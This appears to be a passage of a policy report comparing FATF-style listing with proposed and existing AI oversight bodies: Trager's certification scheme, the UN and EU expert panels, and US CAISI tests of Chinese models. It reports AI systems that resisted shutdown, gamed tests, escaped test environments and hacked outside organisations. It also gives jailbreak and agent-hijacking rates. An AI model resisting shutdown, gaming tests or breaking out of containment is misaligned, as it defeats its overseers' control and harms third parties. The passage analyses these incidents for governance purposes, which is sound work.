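FATF's black list has three countries, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only extra checks for Myanmar.

Like the nuclear inspectors, FATF compares a country's conduct with a written standard, so a country that disputes a finding can cite a statute or a court case.

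### Why banks go further than FATF asks

FATF does not tell banks to treat every customer from a grey-listed country as suspicious. American banks take their legal duties from American law, as National Law Review explains. Banks often drop such customers anyway, because with one mistake a bank could be fined billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments.

Suppose a customer in a grey-listed country earns a bank $50,000 a year, and the bank estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a $1 billion fine. The expected fine is $100,000 a year, so the bank closes the account even though the customer is almost certainly honest. FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters* calls banks "unofficial market enforcers" of FATF's findings.

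Governments also pass the findings on to other businesses. In May 2026 Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) issued a notice about the latest lists, and the city's estate agent regulator posted it on its website.

FATF has a lot of influence but little control over the penalty. It says that extra checks on Myanmar should not interrupt humanitarian aid or money that migrants send home, but a bank that finds those payments unprofitable can still refuse them.

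### What listing achieves

The consequences of being listed include lower foreign investment, more expensive borrowing and slower international payments, according to Just Security. Researchers disagree about how large these effects are. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They used machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to adjust for, and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, or $7.6 billion for a country with a $100 billion economy.

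Part of that very large effect may have other causes. FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and investors may already be leaving them for reasons that no dataset records. In 2016 Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records of international bank transfers and found a smaller change. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. A 2017 study of bank flows by Olga Balakina and two co-authors found no general effect of blacklisting.

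The evidence that listing changes laws is more consistent. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones, and attributed much of this to pressure from banks and investors. FATF had asked for these laws, though passing them does not prove that less money reaches terrorists.

Countermeasures have done much less to change Iran and North Korea. Iran's plan for reform expired in 2018. It ratified a law linked to a UN convention on terrorist financing in October 2025, but a year later FATF was still asking it to criminalise terrorist financing properly, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Both countries were already under heavy sanctions, so they had less foreign business to lose. Their governments also care more about their weapons and allies than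 about access to banks. A government that thought its survival depended on superintelligence might also put developing it ahead of access to banks.

### Complaints about fairness

FATF's members decide by consensus. Most of the 200 countries and territories that follow its standards are not members and take part only through regional bodies. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84% of the effectiveness ratings given to the world's least developed countries were low. The ratings may be accurate, but these countries have the least money to spend on improving. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) similarly argues that the current campaign against fraud depends on countries that may not be able to afford it.

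Rich countries have had an easier time. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating on preventing people from hiding behind anonymous companies, but FATF has never grey-listed it. Being the home of the dollar probably protects the United States. Membership alone does not protect a country, since Turkey and South Africa were both grey-listed while they were members.

FATF has responded with several reforms:

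- Since 2024 it has concentrated its listing process on members, rich countries and places with large financial sectors. It gives the poorest countries more time.
- It has invited Kenya, Jamaica and Nigeria to its meetings as guests.
- In June 2026 it changed its standard on terrorism sanctions so that they do not block humanitarian aid or goods for basic needs, as Ukraine's Ministry of Finance's *Підсумки Пленарного засідання FATF, 17-19 червня 2026 року* (2026) reports.
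- In October 2026 it agreed to tailor assessments to countries with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

The new listing priorities are the most substantial of these changes because they shift scrutiny towards the places that handle most of the money. The guests can speak at meetings but are not members. The humanitarian exemption removes a legal obstacle but gives banks no incentive to take the business.

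### Trager's AI standards organisation

On 3 December 2026, Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed in Foreign Affairs that governments build a similar organisation for AI. They could found it within months through a summit declaration. Members would agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. The organisation would certify countries that met the standards, name those that did not, and ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries.

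The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks and require outside safety tests. They might also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop it. Companies that rent out computing power would report customers' suspicious activity, much as banks do. Countries that complied could get access to advanced models, computing power and trade agreements.

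The idea goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which called the organisation the International AI Organization. It would certify countries rather than companies or projects. To be certified, a country might have to license any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. It might also have to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

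Members would restrict two kinds of trade with uncertified countries:

- **Imports:** They would refuse AI products from those countries, and goods that companies had made with the help of such AI.
- **Exports:** They would withhold chips, advanced models and other things needed to build AI. In Trager's newer version, the Netherlands could refuse to supply chip-making machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan materials for making chips.

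The export ban would be much easier to enforce, because customs officers can find a chip-making machine but can't tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a car door. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest in their 2023 paper that a country should lose its certificate if it keeps trading with uncertified ones. For example, an uncertified country might offer a member $10 billion for chip-making equipment. If selling would cost the member $50 billion in trade with other members, it refuses. But if several large markets leave the organisation and the remaining trade is worth only $8 billion, the member sells, and others then have less reason to stay. They warn that the departure of a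 few key markets could start such a collapse.

### Why no inspectors would enter the laboratories

The organisation would leave governments to supervise their own companies. Inspectors, like the spies Arnold describes, could learn how to build what they were examining, and other countries could use an inspectorate to get those secrets. Smaller countries without expert regulators could invite the organisation to monitor their companies.

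This would avoid the kind of scandal that destroyed UNSCOM and make the scheme easier for the United States and China to accept. But the organisation would have to trust a national regulator that may want its own country's companies to win. Trager points out that anyone can read American laws and executive orders to see whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. That shows whether a rule exists, but not whether officials enforce it against a favoured laboratory. FATF therefore evaluates enforcement as well as laws, and the 2023 paper proposes the same for AI.

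A certificate would also be little evidence of how dangerous any particular project is, because a laboratory could still make a terrible mistake in a country with excellent regulators, and a country might have no dangerous projects even if it lacked a certificate.

Shlomit Wagman (2026), who used to chair FATF's risk group, argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons, because private companies build AI on commercial equipment that is already all over the world. She would judge companies as well as countries. Panels of public and private experts would assess compliance, and those who complied would get access to markets. She is obviously attached to the system she helped run, though she admits it is far from perfect.

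A later article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), suggests that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does on its own or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. If the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause certain work. This plan deals with a dangerous project more directly than certification does, but noticing most of these signs would require access to the laboratories.

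### Whether exclusion could restrain the United States or China

The United States and China have more than four fifths of the world's computing power for AI. Trager would give both permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but would still require them to follow the rules. Presumably neither would ever agree to being listed. The Council in MIRI's draft treaty and FATF have the same weakness. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members have never agreed to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

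Trager thinks the organisation would be worth creating even if both powers stayed out at first. Their companies want customers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf, and they need parts that only a few countries make. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps in the production of AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each item that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 suppliers. He would likewise deny advanced chips to countries without certified AI regulation. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Brazil and Japan to make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests.

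The threat to sales is credible because a company shut out of the European and Indian markets would lose substantial revenue. The threat to supplies is much less credible against the United States. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and it is hard to imagine them cutting off American laboratories. China is easier to exclude, but exporters change their policies as their interests change. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds (Babic and Wong, 2026).

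Exclusion would probably work best on countries other than the United States and China. If American or Chinese rules became strict, a laboratory might move to a country that promised not to regulate it, and a threat to cut off that country's chips could make its government reconsider. Such threats would be useful, but they would not cover the projects that the United States and China fear most. The 2023 paper also excludes military and intelligence projects, and Trager concedes that his organisation could not stop a secret state programme without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

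### Whether it could act within months

FATF can change its rules quickly. It adopted standards on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Putting pressure on a country takes much longer, partly because FATF gives countries time to reform. Monaco is rich and cooperated, but it still spent 28 months on the grey list, which it joined in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF had warned Myanmar that it would consider countermeasures if the country made no further progress by June 2026. In October it only repeated the warning, with a new deadline of February 2027.

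An AI organisation could set shorter deadlines, but trade bans take time to work even after governments impose them. A laboratory that needs three more months to finish training a dangerous model could finish before a ban has much effect.

| What other countries cut off | Effect on a project with three months to go |
|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | None, since new factories take years |
| New chips | None if the laboratory already has enough |
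| Computing power rented abroad | Could stop the project within hours if it depends on this |
| Sales of the finished AI | Reduces future income, but training can continue |

Only the loss of rented computing power would stop this project, and a laboratory that expected to be excluded would use its own chips. An exclusion regime therefore has to take effect years before the danger, by making reckless projects harder to start. The threat of exclusion might also persuade a government to stop the laboratory, if that government values its trade more than the project. Governments would need some other measure for a project that nobody noticed until its last months.

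Trager's timetable also covers only the founding of the organisation. Its members would still have to agree on standards, pass laws and evaluate each other before they could exclude anyone. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades.

### Whether excluded countries would build their own chips

Suppose losing access to foreign chips costs a country $50 billion a year, and building its own chip industry would cost $200 billion and take five years. If the country expects to regain access in two years, the factories would be finished too late to help. If it expects to stay excluded for ten years, the factories would save it $250 billion in the second five years, which is more than they cost to build, so it should start building now.

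The expected length of a country's exclusion therefore matters as much as its severity. The grey list handles this fairly well because each country knows which reforms will get it removed. FATF (2026) reports that Algeria and Namibia were removed in June 2026, and four more countries left in October. But if governments withhold chips to keep a competitor behind, no reform will restore the competitor's access, and it has a strong reason to build its own chips. An AI organisation would have the same effect if the countries on its list were its sponsors' rivals.

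China's experience partly supports this reasoning. The Hindustan Times opinion column *The Jensen Huang Panic* argues that letting Chinese companies use advanced chips in foreign data centres drew their business away from China's own chip factories. Closing that route would presumably send some of that business back. The column also cites reports that tighter American controls slowed Chinese AI within weeks. These claims are compatible, because a country may lose ground now and become harder to exclude later. Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026) summarises an essay by Sebastian Mallaby, who had concluded in April 2026 that Chinese companies were getting around the controls by renting computing power abroad, and that the race was even.

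Excluded countries can also trade with each other. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in China. If the new organisation began certifying countries by its own standards, a government that failed Trager's test could seek approval there. FATF has faced less competition of this kind because most international business still needs dollars and China is a member. Trager's organisation would also need China to join to limit such competition.

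## Expert panels that may warn but not coerce: the United Nations and the European Union

Trager's organisation does not exist yet, but two official panels of experts already assess the dangers of AI. The United Nations appointed one in February 2026 and the European Union appointed the other in June. Neither can give orders. The UN panel reports to governments, which may ignore it. The EU panel can send a formal alert to a regulator, which can take an AI model off the European market.

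### How the UN chose its panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. An earlier group of UN advisers proposed the panel. At the panel's first meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that the earlier group's work had been policy-oriented and that theirs was scientific, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

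More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted to appoint them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflict of interest throughout their term. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

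Only four of the UN panel's 40 members come from the United States or China. The others include a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli. All 40 serve in a personal capacity, and UN officials may not review or approve their findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

The panel still depends on governments. The General Assembly gave it no new money and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute, as long as they do so publicly. The Assembly may also decide in 2027 whether the panel continues, so the panel could lose its mandate if it offended enough governments.

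### What "non-prescriptive" rules out

The panel's mandate is in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. The panel can make findings but cannot recommend measures. Its assessments must synthesise and analyse existing research, so it has no inspectors and no right to demand documents from a laboratory.

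The wording allows the panel to report findings that bear on policy. The UN's climate panel works under a similar rule. In 2018 it reported that, in scenarios that hold warming to about 1.5°C, net carbon dioxide emissions fall to zero around 2050. It described what the goal requires without telling governments to adopt it. The AI panel could likewise write that no known method would keep a certain kind of system under control, or estimate how much a pause would reduce the risk. It could not advise governments to embargo or bomb the laboratory building the system.

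The resolution also limits the panel's work to "the non-military domain". It does not define the term, although armies and ordinary businesses often use the same models. A laboratory run by a defence ministry is presumably outside the panel's mandate, so a government could exclude its most dangerous project by handing it to the military.

### The first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented a preliminary report to governments in Geneva in July 2026. It found that developers lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results.

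The report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make large decisions, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act. Most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

The members broadly agreed with the report, though nobody had to endorse every point. Its conclusions concern AI in general, so a government would find it hard to use them as Clinton used Butler's report on Iraq, and they would give little help to a government that had to decide what to do about one suspicious laboratory.

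### Why the panel may not recommend measures

The resolution does not explain the restriction, but governments would probably not have accepted the panel without it. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so no country objected strongly enough to force a vote. A year later President Trump rejected international regulation of AI altogether. The United States would be very unlikely to accept a panel that could recommend sanctions against American companies.

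The restriction also protects the panel's credibility. An American, a Chinese and an Iranian scientist can agree on what an experiment showed. But if they had to decide whether governments should sabotage a laboratory in one of their countries, they would probably split along national lines, and some might be in danger when they went home.

Protecting access is a weaker reason for now, because the panel works from existing research and has little access to lose. But if it ever asks for confidential test results, companies and governments will want to know what it might do with them. A power to recommend coercion would give those companies and governments more reason to refuse, as with the nuclear inspectors in Iran.

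The restriction would be a drawback in an emergency. Suppose several engineers tell panel members that their laboratory will, within three weeks, switch on an AI that its own staff do not expect to control. The annual report is months away. The panel could issue a brief, but that would need wide agreement among 40 people, and the panel's job is to analyse research, whereas this evidence is a handful of private conversations. If it did publish, it could give a probability and explain what might happen, but it could not say that governments should stop the laboratory.

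A recommendation of coercion might help a government that was unsure whether the experts thought the danger worth acting on. But the panel's larger problems would be that it could not verify the engineers' account and might not agree on a text in time. The UN calls the panel an early-warning system, and a right to enter laboratories or a procedure for urgent statements would do more to make it one than a right to recommend coercion.

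### The call for a global oversight body

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The leaders want companies to test advanced models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

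They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when an AI crosses an agreed capability threshold. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), which relied on Al Jazeera, described a body that would "set and enforce standards". But the Hindustan Times's fuller account lists no power to enforce or to recommend coercion. The statement is not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation.

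A power to convene governments would have suited the emergency above, because it makes them discuss a danger quickly without committing them to any response. If they agree on the threshold beforehand, it is also harder for one country to raise the alarm just because a competitor is ahead. But someone would need access to the model to check whether it had crossed the threshold.

That access is mostly controlled by countries that did not sign. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and all four can veto Security Council decisions. The day after the launch, Trump rejected international regulation in his General Assembly speech, according to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

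Two of the largest American developers had been more willing. Gizmodo reported that in June OpenAI proposed an international organisation to coordinate a worldwide slowdown when needed, shortly after Anthropic said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible. Hallas (2026) notes in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the body the leaders called for is similar to one Anthropic had proposed.

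The companies' support would make inspections easier, but a slowdown could also protect the companies from competitors who are catching up. Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI, which would bind the countries that joined it.

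### How an alert can lead to a ban in Europe

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the AI Office. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they publish their declarations of interest. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four fifths of them to come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Bengio belongs to this panel as well as the UN's, along with two Americans and one Chinese national.

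A warning from the panel can lead to coercion in four steps:

1. **Alert:** The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the EU, or that it meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to give facts and reasons. More than half the members must agree, which means at least 31 of the 60.
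2. **Information:** Under Article 91, the Commission may demand documents and answers from the company.
3. **Evaluation:** Under Article 92, the AI Office may test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code.
4. **Measures:** Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

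The Act calls the last step a request, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. The Commission has a choice at every stage. It can disregard an alert and can investigate without one.

The panel can seek information before it decides whether to send an alert. A member working on a task may ask the AI Office to question a company if a third of the panel agrees. The Office can refuse if the request is disproportionate or would put confidential data at risk.

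"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, much like the suspicion that would lead Karnofsky's agency to consider drastic measures. It is easier to defend here because an alert leads first to questions, which can be justified on weaker evidence than bombing. In the earlier formula, an AI catastrophe causes a loss of 100. If an inquiry causes a loss of 0.1, carries no risk of war, and has a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe if the project is dangerous, it is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 1%. Coercion with a 10% chance of war required 14%.

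### The company's rights and the possible fines

Article 94 gives companies the procedural rights they have under EU product safety law. The Commission must explain a measure and tell the company how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In an urgent case it may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review its decision. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

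Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

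The security executive Edwin Weijdema expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. This seems right for the largest developers, because a company that expects superintelligence to make it enormously rich could treat a 3% fine as a cost of competing, while losing its European customers would keep costing it money.

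### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test came from accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests that had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

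The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Within a week Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews.

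The panel helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every time a model had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

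On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said publicly only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert about these incidents or anything else. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions none, but the panel sends alerts through a secure system, so the public might not hear of one. The Commission did not need an alert in this case because the companies had already reported the incidents.

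The inquiry has been slow for a danger that could grow quickly. The Commission received the replies 117 days after Anthropic's disclosure, and formal proceedings had still not begun. The covert training run in the earlier example took 29 days. The Commission's enforcement powers were new, and it could move faster in an emergency. But the procedure holds companies to account after something has gone wrong, and nobody has yet used it to stop a project in time.

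It also gives companies a reason to say less about incidents, since openness may lead to an investigation. The known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published detailed accounts of their loss-of-control incidents. Virkkunen also told the panel in October about such incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The duty to report serious incidents and the AI Office's anonymous whistleblower channel are meant to stop companies from withholding information. But Herbosch (2026), a member of the panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that although OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, companies may not have to report future ones.

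### What the separation of warning from deciding protects

The panel can raise a concern early because an alert leads to an inquiry, not an automatic ban, and the company can use the inquiry to show that the panel was wrong. If every alert led to a ban, members would want to be nearly certain before sending one, and companies would have a strong reason to attack them personally.

The Commission also has to weigh matters outside the panel's expertise, such as the effect on European businesses and relations with Washington. Unlike a panel of scientists, which nobody can vote out, the Commission can be held responsible for that judgment, since the European Parliament can dismiss it and the courts can annul its decisions.

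The separation is less complete in practice than on paper. The Commission appoints the panel's members and chair, pays them for the work it requests, and helps run their secretariat. The panel supplied questions for the current inquiries, and its members can also test models on the Commission's behalf. The rules partly address this by requiring a member who does such testing to give up any panel task on which it could affect their impartiality. The panel is therefore well protected from AI companies but much less so from the regulator it advises.

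Americans may also distrust the panel because it is mostly European and advises a European regulator about companies that are mostly American. Taking an American model off the market could help a European competitor, the French developer Mistral. Arab News' *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* reports that Mistral opposed the slowdown that American chief executives wanted. The ban on ties to AI providers reduces the risk of bias, and the courts could correct an unfair decision. The Commission could give better evidence of fairness by asking Mistral the same questions after a similar incident.

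Even this mild and lawful procedure could lead to escalation. Bloomberg notes that formal investigations may worsen relations with the United States, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. He could respond with tariffs, and the EU could retaliate. But that would be a trade dispute, and each company could still argue its case in court, whereas a missile strike would destroy a laboratory without a hearing.

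### Where European law stops

The AI Act regulates what companies put on the European market. It mostly exempts research and testing before release, so lawyers dispute whether it covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model got out and affected the EU market. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could show that the companies had failed to assess risks during internal research.

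The official's interpretation is reasonable for a model that breaks into a few computers and then stops. It is much less useful against a system that nobody could recapture, because the law would not apply until the disaster had begun.

| Project | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Model on sale in Europe | Question the company, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines |
| Unreleased model from a company that sells others in Europe | Disputed, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market |
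| Model that anyone can download | Act against the company, but not recall the copies |
| Model from a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe | Almost nothing under the Act |
| Purely military AI | Nothing under the Act |

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* makes the point about downloadable models and criticises the Act for requiring companies to reduce systemic risks without specifying by how much. A company could therefore dispute whether it had broken the law, which is harder when a treaty sets a numerical limit on training.

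Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop the laboratory from training the next one. The Commission's influence depends on the company wanting European customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Commission could question the laboratory in the opening scene and threaten its sales if it sold a chatbot in Europe. If it sold nothing there, the panel could publish what it knew, but the Commission would have no product to withdraw. A company that meant to use superintelligence itself rather than sell it could also leave the European market and keep developing it.

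## National AI testing when the tested models belong to a rival

The conflict of interest is more direct in the United States than in the EU. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American companies and enforces export controls. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish the results. The department can therefore test a foreign competitor's product, publicize the results and restrict trade in that product.

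CAISI does not recommend sanctions or strikes. But it is one of the few official bodies that regularly test a rival country's AI.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, gives these results:

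- **Ability:** The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Cost:** One American model did work of similar quality for 35% less on average.
- **Hijacking:** AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
- **Jailbreaking:** When testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
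- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party claims.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called DeepSeek's models "adversary AI", a phrase quoted by Hong Kong's South China Morning Post in *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). He also said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, although CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company.

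Several of these results concern the quality of the product rather than its danger. Writing worse code at a higher price does not make a model dangerous, and DeepSeek's weakness at hacking made its models less useful to criminals. The results on hijacking and jailbreaking do concern safety, but none of the published findings addresses whether a DeepSeek model might escape human control, which is the fear behind most proposals for a monitoring body.

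### Three later evaluations

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* ranks it as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American ones. The model scored 40% on one set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but came first on one mathematics test with 93.1%, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%.

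The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 explains its method more fully. CAISI borrowed a technique from school testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI then put ability on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

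According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own tests had put it level with American models only two months old. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests, as some of CAISI's scores suggest:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
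| Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| University mathematics contest | 96% | 95% | 96% |

CAISI gave hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equal weight. If it had counted mathematics more heavily, the lag would have been shorter.

There are good reasons to trust the work. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, which an agency interested only in making American companies look good would have left out. But outsiders can't repeat the software test, because CAISI keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on the answers. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score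 from only some of the tasks.

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Lutnick again publicised the result as proof of an American lead.

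But the two institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do. This is the right way to compare the models' abilities but a poor way to judge which one helps criminals more, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking the network, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it. A rival's model can therefore be less advanced but more dangerous to the public, since a criminal might get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

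### Whether restrictions followed

CAISI did not announce a restriction with any of these four evaluations, and some of the first American bans on DeepSeek came before them. In January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and Texas barred it from state government devices. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems. The September evaluation may have helped the supporters of that law, but members of Congress had already proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices in February. That December, however, Trump loosened controls on chip sales to China. The evaluations seem to have given officials arguments for policies they already favoured.

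China's foreign ministry objected to the early bans, accusing other governments of stretching national security to cover trade and technology. CAISI's first evaluation partly supports this complaint, because it presents price and popularity alongside security. A Chinese critic could also point out that CAISI measures how often models repeat misleading claims from Beijing but reports no similar test for misleading claims from Washington.

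Some American experts have doubts about AI testing in general. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Duffy and NIST's former chief AI adviser, Tabassi, warns that there is no settled science of assessing the most advanced models and that published results often leave out their uncertainty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the British institute's own view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. It also reports the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. A government should therefore be more cautious about punishing a rival for a high score than about being reassured by a low one.

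### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

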